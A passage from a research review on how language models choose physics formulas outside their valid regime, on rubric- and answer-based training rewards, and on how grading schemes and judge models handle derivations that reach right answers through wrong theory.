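One of their tests suggests that choosing the formula is also hard. They gave DeepSeek the outside versions of 17 mechanisms, with thinking off. It solved 23 percent with no help, 54 percent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 percent with only the right formula.

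### Leading models with thinking on

The team collected 46 "regime traps", textbook problems with one condition changed so that the original method fails. The table gives accuracy on the traps and on the original problems. The results for leading models change a great deal when the models reason before answering.

| Model | Traps, thinking off | Traps, thinking on | Originals, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
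| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (38 of the traps) | 71.1% | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.4% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (38 of the traps) | 8.8% | 28.9% | 54.4% |

With thinking on, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 97 to 99 percent of the traps and did slightly better on them than on the originals. On these problems, they almost never made formula errors that changed the answer. This result matters as much as the 13-to-57-point drop, because people who use a leading model for physics will often have thinking on.

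The team did not run either model on the 72 mechanisms with thinking on, so it is unclear how far the result extends. With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B solved 94 percent of the traps it was given but still lost 13 points of accuracy between the inside and outside versions of the mechanisms, many of which need uncommon formulas. A leading model might also lose some accuracy on the mechanisms, though probably less.

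### Judging a formula invalid and then using it

In another test, DeepSeek, with thinking off, had to report with each answer whether the standard formula holds. It judged the formula invalid for 32 percent of outside problems and 6 percent of inside ones, so its judgement carried some information. But the judgement had no visible effect on its errors. Its wrong outside answers matched the formula's value 52 percent of the time when it had judged the formula valid and 53 percent of the time when it had judged it invalid.

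Asking models to judge the standard formula before solving the problem did not help either. Three models judged it invalid in 2 to 18 percent of outside problems. Reminding each model of its verdict and asking it to solve the problem accordingly changed overall accuracy by less than one point, compared with asking for a solution without the reminder.

A solver can write that Stokes' law fails for a particle this small and still report 4.16 micrometres per second. A grader who gives credit for the remark also needs to check which formula the solver used to get the number.

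### Misuse that leaves the answer right

The experiment exposes misuse of the standard formula by using problems where the formula and the correct theory give different answers. The formula alone cannot give the right answer to a problem outside its regime, and using it on a problem inside its regime is legitimate. The study therefore cannot count derivations that reach the right answer using a theory from the wrong regime, as in the escape-radius problem.

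The scores of 97 to 99 percent are still relevant to problems where the wrong formula happens to give the right number. A solver usually cannot identify these problems in advance, so a model that picks the right formula when the choice affects the answer probably also picks it in many problems where the choice does not. This inference is weaker for derivations that textbooks repeat, such as the Newtonian one for the escape radius, because a model may have learned the derivation along with the answer.

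The closest direct evidence is the rerun described earlier, in which only about half of a small model's rare correct programs stayed correct with new numbers. The other half were right by coincidence, but probably not simply because they used a formula outside its regime. The standard formula alone misses by at least 15 percent, so a lucky program must have contained something else, perhaps a second error that offset the first. The finding also comes from problems the model almost never solved, where lucky answers make up an unusually large share of the right ones.

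### Worlds with different laws

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changed the laws of physics instead of the conditions. In one invented world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). Another follows Aristotle, so heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops soon after it is no longer pushed. In "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 percent a second, and friction does not cause this decay.

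The models are given ten or twelve observations in everyday language, but not these laws. They infer rules, restate them in a usable form, predict what will happen in new situations, and review their own work. Each stage runs in a fresh session that receives only the text of earlier stages. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. Together they passed every required stage in 6 of 15 attempts in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. The final review did not count towards a pass.

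Models reverted to familiar physics at different stages. In the F = mv world, Gemini inferred F = ma in four of its five attempts, although the observations contradicted that law. But none of the 45 numerical predictions in that world had the right direction of change but a ratio from ordinary physics.

In Decay World, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common error was to apply the decay to energy and calculate the measured quantity from that. For example, a weight on a spring that starts with an amplitude of 10 cm has an amplitude of 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds in Decay World. If energy lost 1 percent a second instead, the amplitude, which varies as the square root of the energy, would be about 6 cm. Checking only whether the amplitude grows or shrinks would have missed the error.

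The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. When an attempt contained an error, they reported no earlier mistake in their final review 83 percent of the time for F = mv, 78 percent for Aristotle and 67 percent for Decay World.

Five attempts per model in each world are too few to rank the models. The grading is also strict, since an answer fails if it uses a forbidden word such as "friction", even only to say that there is none. Two judge models graded the work, and a human settled their disagreements. The human agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases for Aristotle's world but only 2 of 12 for F = mv, so neither judge was reliably better. Ordinary physics problems do not ask a solver to set aside true laws. Still, Zhang found that leading models made much the same mistake as DeepSeek did when run without thinking, stating one rule and calculating with another.

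### Rewarding right answers

Ran and colleagues also tested whether rewarding only right answers teaches a model where formulas apply. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on inside and outside problems. They split 70 mechanisms into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped the groups.

Accuracy on the 46 regime traps rose from 35 to 55 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 2 to 17 percent for Qwen3-8B. This put Qwen3.5-9B about level with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash when both had thinking off. Where a model learned to solve the outside version of a mechanism, its accuracy on the inside version did not fall and often improved.

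The team measured whether a model can tell when a formula applies by taking the share of outside problems for which it calls the standard formula invalid and subtracting the same share for inside problems. A model with perfect judgement scores 100, and one that cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart scores 0. DeepSeek calls the formula invalid on 32 percent of outside problems and 6 percent of inside problems, so it scores about 26. Training on answers lowered the score by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B on the mechanisms that the models learned to solve. The drop for Qwen3-8B is only just distinguishable from zero.

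So the models became better at solving the problems and worse at identifying when the standard formula holds. Part of this decline may be fairly harmless. A model that has learned to use the general formula everywhere may treat it as the standard one and correctly report that it holds. The team acknowledges that its training results cannot distinguish a model that picks a formula to suit the regime from one that always uses the general formula. The remaining errors are harder to explain this way, because on mechanisms outside the training group, the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that matched the inapplicable formula rose from 31 to about 51 percent.

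In another run, the team gave part of the reward for judging correctly whether the formula applies. On mechanisms outside the training group, this raised the judgement score 25 points above answer-only training for Qwen3-8B and 55 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The team had also required in advance that accuracy stay within 3 points of answer-only training, and neither model met that requirement. DeepSeek's errors are another reason for caution, because a model that gets better at judging whether a formula applies will not necessarily get better at using it.

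Another option is to require more of the answer for full reward. In the run described earlier, a program earned it only by solving both versions of a problem. This added 3.1 points to accuracy, with an interval that includes zero.

None of these rewards works well when a model almost never reaches the right answer. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and strengthens whatever the successful ones did, so it learns nothing from a group in which all eight fail or all eight succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

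1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

This is 4 percent when p is 0.5 percent, and 57 percent when p is 10 percent. The results follow the same pattern. Among mechanisms that Qwen3-8B did not already solve most of the time, it learned 6 of the 32 it initially solved less than 0.5 percent of the time, and all 10 it initially solved more than 10 percent of the time.

Worked examples helped with the difficult mechanisms. The team took 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had failed to learn and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four example programs to show the model before reinforcement learning. Having examples raised final accuracy on the outside problems by 61 points. Stating the formula in a sentence in the training data had no clear effect. A smaller replication with another model gave results in the same direction but did not meet the team's criterion.

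In a different approach, a copy of Qwen3-8B that was given the correct formula guided the training word by word. Accuracy on seven mechanisms that the model had never solved rose from 0 to 71 percent. When the copy was given the formula for a different mechanism, accuracy stayed at zero. Neither the examples nor the guidance clearly made the models better at identifying when a formula applies.

### Rewarding the derivation with a rubric

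All these rewards depend on a program's output or a yes-or-no judgement. Mang and colleagues, whose six types of false positive appeared in the previous section, replaced the reward for right answers with one based on the whole solution.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each mathematics problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method, and its criteria target known faults, for instance by requiring the solver to check the conditions of an operation. The instructions include a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square, with one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for drawing the conclusion. A solver who shows only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square.

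Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, some from the small model and some from Gemini itself. When people checked 1,320 of the scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict Gemini's score from the problem, the rubric and the solution. They used this reward model to train another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, and compared it with a copy trained the same way but rewarded for right answers.

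The reward model detected false positives better than the two alternatives tested. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar-sized model given only a list of the six types, and 0.38 for a process reward model, which scores individual steps. But 17.6 percent of the right-answer solutions that it gave ten out of ten were false positives.

The main result uses Verified Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts both reaches the right answer and passes Gemini's check of the reasoning. On the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, the score was 26.7 percent (about 8 problems) with the answer reward and 62.6 percent (about 19) with the rubric reward. The gap between the ordinary and verified scores fell from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that the ordinary score also rose, from about 58 to about 84 percent.

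The most serious faults became less common:

| Type of false positive | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

Of the two error types closest to wrong-regime reasoning, neglected preconditions fell by about half and unverified assumptions by only 22 percent. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in irrelevant errors to longer solutions, which create more chances for slips. For example, the rubric-trained model correctly proved that a point in one problem returns to its starting place after every two rounds, but then miscopied a coordinate while checking its answer.

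The table probably overstates the improvement, because it leaves out the false positives to which Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, and the reward cannot discourage these. When people read a smaller sample, the rubric-trained model had produced about a fifth more sound solutions than the answer-trained one, but 33 percent of its right answers (153 of 457) still had unsound solutions, only a few points below the 38 percent already reported for the answer-trained model. This is consistent with the AIME result, since a model can find a sound solution to many more problems at least once in 1,024 attempts while still producing plenty of unsound ones.

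The comparison also has a confound. Gemini, a much stronger model, wrote the rubrics, scored the sample solutions and checked the final results. The answer-trained model got no such help in training, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's judgement rather than from the rubric format. The obvious control is to have Gemini score solutions without a rubric. Mang and colleagues say this would take too many calls, about 200 per problem, but their estimate assumes that Gemini would score every step separately. Scoring each whole solution without a rubric should take no more calls than scoring it with one, which they had already done.

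Gemini's role as checker is less of a problem, at least for comparing the two models. Of the solutions that people judged unsound, it passed 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the answer-trained model, so it showed no sign of favouring the model it had helped to train.

### Rewarding the set-up of a physics problem

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, used a rubric to reward physics solutions. They trained small models, which can read diagrams, to describe a problem before calculating anything. The description covers the quantity to find, the constraints, the governing principles and how they apply, and the resulting equations. The models first imitated examples written by a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning.

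The reward gives 1 point for the right answer, 0.5 for following the format, and up to 1 for meeting the 8 to 12 criteria in a rubric. The criteria cover reading the diagram, choosing the concepts and constraints, planning the solution and carrying it out. A solution that uses the wrong physics but reaches the right answer still gets at least 1.5 of the 2.5 points if its format is correct. A judge model decides whether a solution meets each criterion, and it agreed with people on 88 percent of 498 such decisions.

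The method raised accuracy on three physics benchmarks by an average of about 3 points compared with rewarding answers alone. The gains were larger for weaker models, and the strongest of the four did slightly worse on two of the benchmarks. The rubric accounts for only part of the gain. Removing the rubric lowered one model's average accuracy by 1.3 points, while removing the imitation stage lowered it by 3.7. All these scores are for final answers, so they do not show whether the trained models chose the right physics more often.

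In a separate test of the set-up, Zhang and colleagues had the same weak model attempt 400 problems with different descriptions to work from. It solved 72 with no description, 80 with its own and 154 with one from a stronger model. A good set-up clearly helps, but the description can include the equations as well as the principles, so the stronger model may have done most of the solving and not just chosen the theory.

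The two checks used to select training examples could also let some wrong-regime derivations through. Gemini first checked that each description was coherent, specific and consistent with the problem. Another model then followed the description, and the team kept the description only if the resulting answer was right. A description that applied Newtonian mechanics to the escape of light would pass this second check, so only Gemini's check could have removed it.

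Training on these examples also made models less likely to check their work. In 500 responses from one model, the share containing words like "wait" or "verify" fell from 62 percent to 1 percent after the imitation stage. Less checking shortens the responses, but it may also remove the step where a solver would notice that a result lies outside the regime where the formula used to get it is valid.

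## How to grade the choice of theory with a rubric

The Newtonian derivation of the escape radius is a good test of any scheme for grading derivations. Its algebra and its answer, 2GM/c², are correct, so its only error is using Newtonian mechanics for light. Several science benchmarks already grade more than the answer, and they would treat this derivation very differently.

### What existing schemes do with a wrong theory

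Xu and colleagues score each step 1 if it is physically and mathematically correct, 0.5 if it has the right idea but contains a slip or lacks a condition, and 0 if it is physically wrong, mathematically invalid or irrelevant. The Newtonian derivation has about four steps: equate the kinetic energy with the energy needed to escape, cancel the mass, set the speed to c, and solve for r. The third step is wrong because the formula for kinetic energy does not hold at that speed. A judge that notices this should give the step 0, but might give it 0.5, treating the error as a missing condition. A judge that compares each line only with the one before will give it 1.

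The last step is also hard to grade, because it follows correctly from a false step. The published examples are inconsistent about this. In one, a model misread the peak spacing in a spectrum and got 0 for that step, then 0.5 for correctly putting the wrong spacing into the next formula. In another, a model made an algebraic error and got 0 for the integration that followed from it. Depending on such grading decisions, the Newtonian derivation could average anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

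Averaging the step scores also shrinks the penalty for a wrong theory. If one step out of n is false, the score is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four steps and 0.9 for ten. A solver who writes out more of the algebra therefore loses less for the same wrong theory.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, match formulas instead of judging steps. They turn each reference solution into a graph, with arrows from each formula to the formulas derived from it. A program then looks for equivalent formulas in the response. Each match earns credit, and so does every formula that the graph lists as a prerequisite of a match. If M is the set of matched formulas, P the set of their prerequisites and F the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

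S = |M ∪ P| / |F|.

A graph for the escape radius might run from the equation for spacetime around the mass, through the speed of an outward light ray, to r = 2GM/c². The Newtonian solver matches only the last formula, but it also gets credit for that formula's prerequisites, so it scores 100 percent. This is by design, since the prompt for building the graphs requires that a correct final answer earn full marks. Compared with final-answer scoring, the scheme can therefore change a score only by giving partial credit to a wrong answer.

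The scheme assumes that anyone who reaches a formula has also reached its prerequisites. This is untrue of any false positive, and of one of the benchmark's own published examples. The problem gives an electric field of strength A e^(−br)/r, pointing away from the origin, and asks for the charge density and the total charge. The reference solution gives the density for a different field, A e^(−br)/r². The total charge is zero for both fields, so the reference solution gets the right total from the wrong density. A solver who writes only Q = 0 matches the last formula in the graph. The other 23 formulas are all prerequisites of that one, so this solver gets full marks, including credit for the wrong density.

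The graph scores ranked 70 solutions somewhat as experts did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge model that marked each solution only as right or wrong reached 0.29, so reading the formulas improved agreement with the experts modestly.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each research-level problem. Experts write pass/fail items worth ten points in total, a judge model awards the points, and a score of seven or more counts as a success. In a sample problem on waves in a magnetised plasma, a solver earns a point for the general equation that gives the waves' frequency and another for simplifying it correctly when the plasma is cold.

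Whether the Newtonian derivation passes such a rubric depends on which items the rubric's author writes. If the items cover only the algebra and the final radius, the Newtonian solver passes. If they name equations from general relativity, the Newtonian solver fails, but a relativistic solver who works in different coordinates may fail too.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked models to propose formulas that fit real scientific data and gave each formula two separate scores. The first measures how well the formula predicts data held back from the model, on a scale where the best published formula gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The second is the share of items the formula meets on a checklist of scientific validity drawn from the source papers. On a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula included a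 resonance (a sharp peak at a particular energy) that does not exist, and it failed the validity checks despite its good fit.

A single combined score could have hidden that failure. When two models' formulas for the same task differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid only 53.6 percent of the time (counting ties as half), barely above chance. But the checks apply only to the formula and not to the reasoning behind it, so 2GM/c² would do well on both scores whichever theory it came from. The useful part of the scheme for grading derivations is the separate reporting of the two scores.

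### Marking the physics apart from the mathematics

Physics education researchers have worked on this problem with human students. Docktor and Heller, at the University of Minnesota, developed a rubric that separately scores "reasonably independent categories" of problem-solving skill. *Assessing student written problem solutions* (Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues, 2016) presents a version with five categories, each scored from 0 to 5: the description of the problem, the physics approach, the application of the physics to the specific case, the mathematics, and the logical progression of the whole. The physics approach is the choice of concepts and principles. It scores 5 if it is appropriate and complete, and 1 if every principle chosen is inappropriate.

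To avoid penalising one error several times, raters judge later work by its consistency with the earlier error. A lenient rater could therefore give the Newtonian derivation 1 for its approach and 5 each for application, mathematics and logic. Raters do not score the description when the solver did not need one, so the total would be 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The separate scores show that the approach was wrong, but the total looks like that of a good solution with a few slips. Docktor and colleagues designed the rubric for research on problem solving, and they say it is not meant for assigning grades.

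They found good evidence for scoring the approach separately. In 918 exam solutions, the correlation between the scores for physics approach and mathematics was 0.01 after allowing for the other categories, so a student's algebra was almost no guide to their choice of physics. The approach score did correlate with the application score (0.47), which they attribute to the difficulty of applying a wrong approach correctly. The escape radius problem is unusual because a wrong approach is so easy to apply.

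Human raters needed practice to use the rubric consistently. A researcher and a high-school teacher scored 20 solutions to each of eight problems and discussed their scores after each set. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.52 on the first problem and 0.79 on the eighth. Agreement reached 0.94 when they rescored the first set a month later, but they had already discussed those solutions. For graduate students who were given only written training materials, agreement with the rubric's developers was 0.32 to 0.43.

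Raters found it hard to agree on the choice of physics. The two experienced raters gave identical scores for it on between 40 and 95 percent of solutions, depending on the problem. One group of graduate students matched the developers exactly only 25 percent of the time, even after training. Part of the reason is that the wording is general, so each rater has to decide what counts as a "minor" omission. In their discussions, the experienced raters worked out what each score meant for the particular problem. A strategy rubric puts those decisions in writing before anyone starts marking.

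### Building a strategy rubric

The author begins with the quantity that determines the regime. For the pendulum, this is the release angle. For a particle falling through air, it is the particle's size compared with the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. For the escape radius, it is the escaping object's speed compared with c, not the strength of gravity. The author also needs to specify the required accuracy, because the regime depends on it.

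The rubric should next list the acceptable theories. For the escape radius, the list has one entry, general relativity, but a solver can use it in several ways. For example, a solver can find where an outward light ray stands still, using the time kept by falling clocks, or use coordinates designed to follow light rays. The list should describe the theory and give such routes as examples, because the rubric's author is unlikely to think of all of them.

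A rubric item that requires a reason for using the theory distinguishes a solver who chose the theory from one who happened to use it. The reason should connect the theory to the quantity that determines which theory applies, as in "Light moves at c, so I need a relativistic theory of gravity." A hurried grader may also accept "Gravity is the only force, so energy is conserved," but that sentence doesn't make this connection.

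The execution items cover the equations, the algebra and the result. They should require the solver to use the theory named earlier, since a model can declare a formula invalid and then calculate with it, as DeepSeek did in the experiments of Ran and colleagues. Execution can also go wrong within the right theory. In Schwarzschild coordinates, the speed of a radial light ray is ±c(1 − 2GM/rc²), which is zero at r = 2GM/c². A solver might conclude from this that light cannot get out, but the speed is zero for inward rays too, so the same argument would also imply, falsely, that light cannot get in. This solver should get the marks for the theory and lose some for execution.

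The last item is a check against a limiting case, a simple extreme where the answer is already known. The rubric's author has to choose a case where Newtonian mechanics and general relativity disagree. The Earth's escape speed of 11.2 km/s doesn't separate them, because Newtonian mechanics holds there and a Newtonian solver can get the right value from the same energy equation. A more useful check is the speed at which light from just outside the critical radius reaches a distant observer, which is almost zero in Newtonian mechanics but c in general relativity.

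The table applies these five steps to two solutions. The solutions and the points are invented for illustration. The relativistic solver notes that light moves at c, chooses general relativity for that reason, sets the outward speed c − √(2GM/r) to zero, solves for r, and checks that the speed approaches c far from the mass. The Newtonian solver also notes that light moves at c, but appeals to conservation of energy, solves ½mc² = GMm/r, and checks the result against the Earth's escape speed. The grader is lenient and gives the point for any stated reason and for any correct limiting case, and execution only has to be consistent with the chosen theory.

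| Item | Points | Relativistic | Newtonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the quantity that sets the regime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses a theory that holds for light near a large mass | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a reason for the choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes a suitable equation for escape | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Solves it correctly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obtains r = 2GM/c² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks a limiting case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

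### Added points and gates

The Newtonian solution loses every point the rubric assigns to the choice of theory, but it earns enough points for its algebra to reach the pass mark of 7.

Stricter wording helps. If the rubric requires the reason to connect the theory to the speed of light, and the limiting case to be the one with the distant observer, the Newtonian solver loses two more points and fails with 6. But a relativistic solver who gives no reason, checks no limiting case, does not mention what sets the regime and loses one point for algebra also gets 6, so the total does not distinguish a terse solution with a slip from one that uses the wrong physics.

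The author could instead make the theory worth more. If the rubric has 10 points, the pass mark is T and the choice of theory is worth w, a solution with the wrong theory can score up to 10 − w. It can pass whenever

w ≤ 10 − T.

With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, the choice of theory must be worth more than 3 points to keep a solver with the wrong theory from passing. If it is worth 4, that solver can earn at most 6. But a solver with the right theory then needs only 3 of the remaining 6 points, so the heavier weighting also lets through poorer execution.

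Making the theory item a requirement for passing avoids this side effect. The item can stay at 2 points. The Newtonian solution still scores 8, which fairly reflects its algebra, but it fails. The format that Wang, Lin and colleagues use doesn't allow such a rule, because their success criterion depends only on the total score.

Huang and colleagues do use a gate in their validity score, though for a different purpose. They calculate it as

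validity = a × (items met / all items),

where a is 0 if the formula cheats, for example by containing a lookup table or too many fitted constants, and 1 otherwise. A formula that cheats scores 0 however many other items it meets. Depending on the model, between 0 and 9.3 percent of tasks failed this check. Checking for a lookup table is fairly straightforward, which makes it a good subject for a gate. Deciding whether a theory applies takes more judgement.

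A gate makes mistakes in the rubric more harmful. Suppose the escape-radius rubric accepts only one set of coordinates, and a solver gives a completely sound solution in another. If the rubric adds up points, the solver loses 2 and still passes with 8, but a gate would fail the solution.

The gate is worth having if it fails more wrong-theory solutions than valid ones. As an invented example, say 100 solutions reach the right answer, 80 of them relativistic and 20 Newtonian, and 10 of the relativistic ones take a route missing from the author's list. Added points pass all 100, so 20 marks are wrong. The gate fails the 20 Newtonian solutions and the 10 unlisted ones, so 10 marks are wrong. If only 2 of the 100 were Newtonian and the list still missed 10 valid solutions, the gate would give 10 wrong marks and added points only 2. This is a realistic worry for strong models, which need a more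 complete list because the best ones rarely fall for regime traps when they reason before answering.

A rubric's author can also be wrong about the regime. A pendulum rubric whose gate demands an exact treatment at every angle would fail a solver who used the small-angle formula for a 5-degree swing, where the approximation is justified. A judge model may not correct such a mistake. Wang, Lin and colleagues instruct their judge model to treat the rubric as the "gold standard" even if it judges the rubric to be wrong. This keeps the marking consistent, but it leaves the author's review process as the only protection against a bad item.

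A sensible safeguard is to have a person read every solution that reaches the right answer but fails the gate. Most problems should have few of these, and each is either a false positive or a sound solution that the author did not anticipate. If it is sound, the author can add its route to the list and have the other solutions marked again.

### Valid routes that the author did not expect

The main objection to rubrics is that solvers lose marks for departing from the author's method, and the mistaken gate is an extreme case of this. The risk is especially high when a rubric is built around one worked solution.

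In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) generate engineering problems from templates that also compute every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. These quantities and the final answer are the milestones, and a response's milestone coverage is the share of them that it states. They acknowledge that a valid route that bypasses a milestone gets no credit for it. A correct derivation that states only one of three milestones therefore scores one third.

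The pendulum problem shows how unhelpful milestone coverage can be as a score. Suppose the reference solution has three milestones: the length of the first rod (1.00 metre), the length of the second (4.00 metres) and the period (4.74 seconds). A solver who knows that the period at a fixed release angle is proportional to √L doubles the first period and states only the third milestone. A solver who misuses the small-angle formula gets 1.40 metres, 5.60 metres and 4.74 seconds, and so also matches only the third. Both derivations score one third, though the first is the neatest and the second is unsound.

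Gull and colleagues say the measure shows how much of the reference route a derivation states, not whether the derivation is free of error. The distinction affects their results. On one version of the measure, Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference disappears when they leave out milestones that the model's own route did not need. The checks that run without a judge model also flagged none of the 60 misstated physics rules that the team planted behind correct answers.

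*PRISM-Physics*, at the other extreme, gives credit for the whole graph to a solver who skips the reference route but reaches the final formula. Unusual derivations that reach it therefore get full credit, but so does the Newtonian one. Both schemes compare a response with a single reference solution, so neither can distinguish a missing step that the solver did not need from one that the solver got wrong.

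Benchmarks and teachers use three remedies. One is to list several acceptable strategies, as in the rubric above. Such a list is easy to apply, and two graders using it should usually agree, but it may be incomplete.

Another option is to write criteria without naming a method. Docktor and colleagues give the example of finding the electric field that accelerates a carbon monoxide ion to a given speed over 0.8 metres. A student can use Newton's second law and then the equations of motion, or equate the work done by the field with the ion's kinetic energy. Both give 1,160 newtons per coulomb, and both can score 5 for the physics approach, because the rubric only requires the approach to be appropriate and complete. It does not require a diagram either. But neutral criteria depend more on the grader's judgement, because the grader has to know enough physics to recognise an appropriate approach.

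The third remedy is to grade the solver's own derivation, as Xu and colleagues do, so that a solution doesn't lose marks just for taking an unexpected route. This is the most demanding remedy for the grader. With no reference route to compare against, the grader has to notice unaided that, for example, the solver has applied a formula for slow-moving bodies to light. The next section discusses how reliably graders notice such errors.

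The remedies can be combined. For the escape radius, a method-neutral gate could require "a theory that holds for objects moving at c near a large mass". The rubric's author could list known routes through general relativity as examples and say the list is incomplete. The grader would then apply the execution items to whatever route the solver took. An unlisted route would take the grader some thought, but the solver would not lose the mark for using it.

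### What the solver needs to be told

A grader using a rubric can only assess what is on the page, and good solvers leave a lot out. Docktor and colleagues used an earlier version of their rubric to score 159 textbook and instructor solutions, many of which gave little explicit reasoning. Raters can mark a category as "not applicable" if the solver probably made the right decision without writing it down, and almost all the scores were either "not applicable" or the maximum. This is reasonable for an instructor whose competence is not in doubt, but whether a model made the right decision may be what the grader is trying to find out.

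A written solution can also leave out false reasoning. Docktor and colleagues interviewed eight students about their solutions and scored the work with and without the interviews. The scores were nearly the same, but one student's application of the physics looked better on paper than it was, because the false reasoning came out only in the interview.

The question should therefore say that the derivation will be graded, and ask for the theory used and the reason it applies. Xu and colleagues tell models to show the governing equations, the simplifications and any approximations, which gives a grader most of what is needed to identify the theory, but not the reason for choosing it. The instructions in *PRISM-Physics* are less suitable because they tell the model to "use less text and more formulas", which discourages it from justifying the choice. The question should also ask for the reasons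 in the response itself, because some models produce separate reasoning text before they answer, and the checks in *EngTrace* do not cover that text.

Without such instructions, graders may disagree about how much explanation is enough. In one problem from Xu and colleagues, the solver must find the change in entropy when two identical balls at different temperatures come into contact. A model used the standard formula, mc ln(T_f/T_i) for each ball, and got the right answer. A judge model gave the step 0.5 because the response did not describe the reversible process behind the formula. A human expert gave it 1 because the formula depends only on the initial and final temperatures. Either standard is defensible, but the model being graded was not told which one applied.

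Solvers also need to know the accuracy required and whether they may quote a known result. For example, "The Schwarzschild radius is 2GM/c²" is true and comes from the right theory, but it is a complete answer only if solvers may quote results, because it contains no derivation. In their guidelines for question writers, Wang, Lin and colleagues also require the problem to define all the necessary background, variables and assumptions, so that a solver does not fail for lack of information.

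For the escape radius, the instruction could read: "Derive the radius instead of quoting it. Name the theory you use and explain why it applies here. Any valid method is acceptable, and both the derivation and the answer will be marked." This wording doesn't mention relativity or the speed of light, so it doesn't reveal which theory to use.

Asking for a reason may still prompt a solver to check something it would otherwise have overlooked. The score then measures how well the solver chooses a theory when reminded to think about the choice, which may be better than it does unprompted. Question writers can at least avoid signalling a trap by putting the same request in every problem, including those where the familiar theory is right.

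## Tests of whether graders notice bad reasoning behind a right answer

A strategy rubric works only if the grader notices when a solver's theory does not apply. Graders have less reason to look for such a mistake when the final answer is right. Researchers have begun to test how often graders, mostly judge models, still find it in those cases.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

The closest test for physics is *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a September 2026 study led from Durham University. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from HLE in numbered steps. The models made all the mistakes in the 237 solutions themselves, since the researchers planted none.

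Each solution is labeled for whether its final answer is right and which step, if any, is the first false one. A step is false if it misstates the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solver's own earlier reasoning. Omitting a proof or abandoning an approach doesn't count as a false step, but any false claim does, even if the solver later corrects it. By this standard, the Newtonian derivation of the escape radius contains a false step, because ½mv² is not the kinetic energy of light. Recalling a true formula without deriving it is not a false step, although Ren and colleagues might call it a shortcut.

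The labels came from two separate sources. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated all of them, with one proposing labels and the other challenging them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which source each label came from.

In the final labels, 130 solutions are clean, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but contain a false step. About 16 percent of the right answers therefore contain an error, but most of these errors are harmless. Eight are in an approach that the solver abandoned or repaired, seven are in side remarks, and another seven are slips in numbers or algebra that could not affect the result. In one of these slips, the solver introduced the same stray factor, either 1 or −1, into two expressions, and it cancelled when they were multiplied.

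Only two of the 24 solutions have an error in the argument that the answer depends on. One question asks what changes in a model of a violin when the player clips a mute, a small weight, to the bridge. Part of the answer is whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The solver said "down" because the amplitude of the resonance falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass.

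The other question comes from a theory with extra dimensions, in which one particle shows up as a series of heavier ones called Kaluza–Klein states. It asks how many of the eigenvalues that fix the masses of these states are below 14. The solver argued from a symmetry between two related equations that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, then used a wrong frequency to estimate their size. It counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The supposed pair is two different eigenvalues, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is correct. If the threshold had been 11.8, the correct count would have been two, which is impossible if every nonzero eigenvalue occurs twice.

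The violin solver confused two quantities. Only the second case resembles a wrong-regime derivation, because it uses a symmetry argument to reach a conclusion that the symmetry does not support. The researchers offer the two cases as illustrations and do not estimate a rate from them.

### What the reference answer adds

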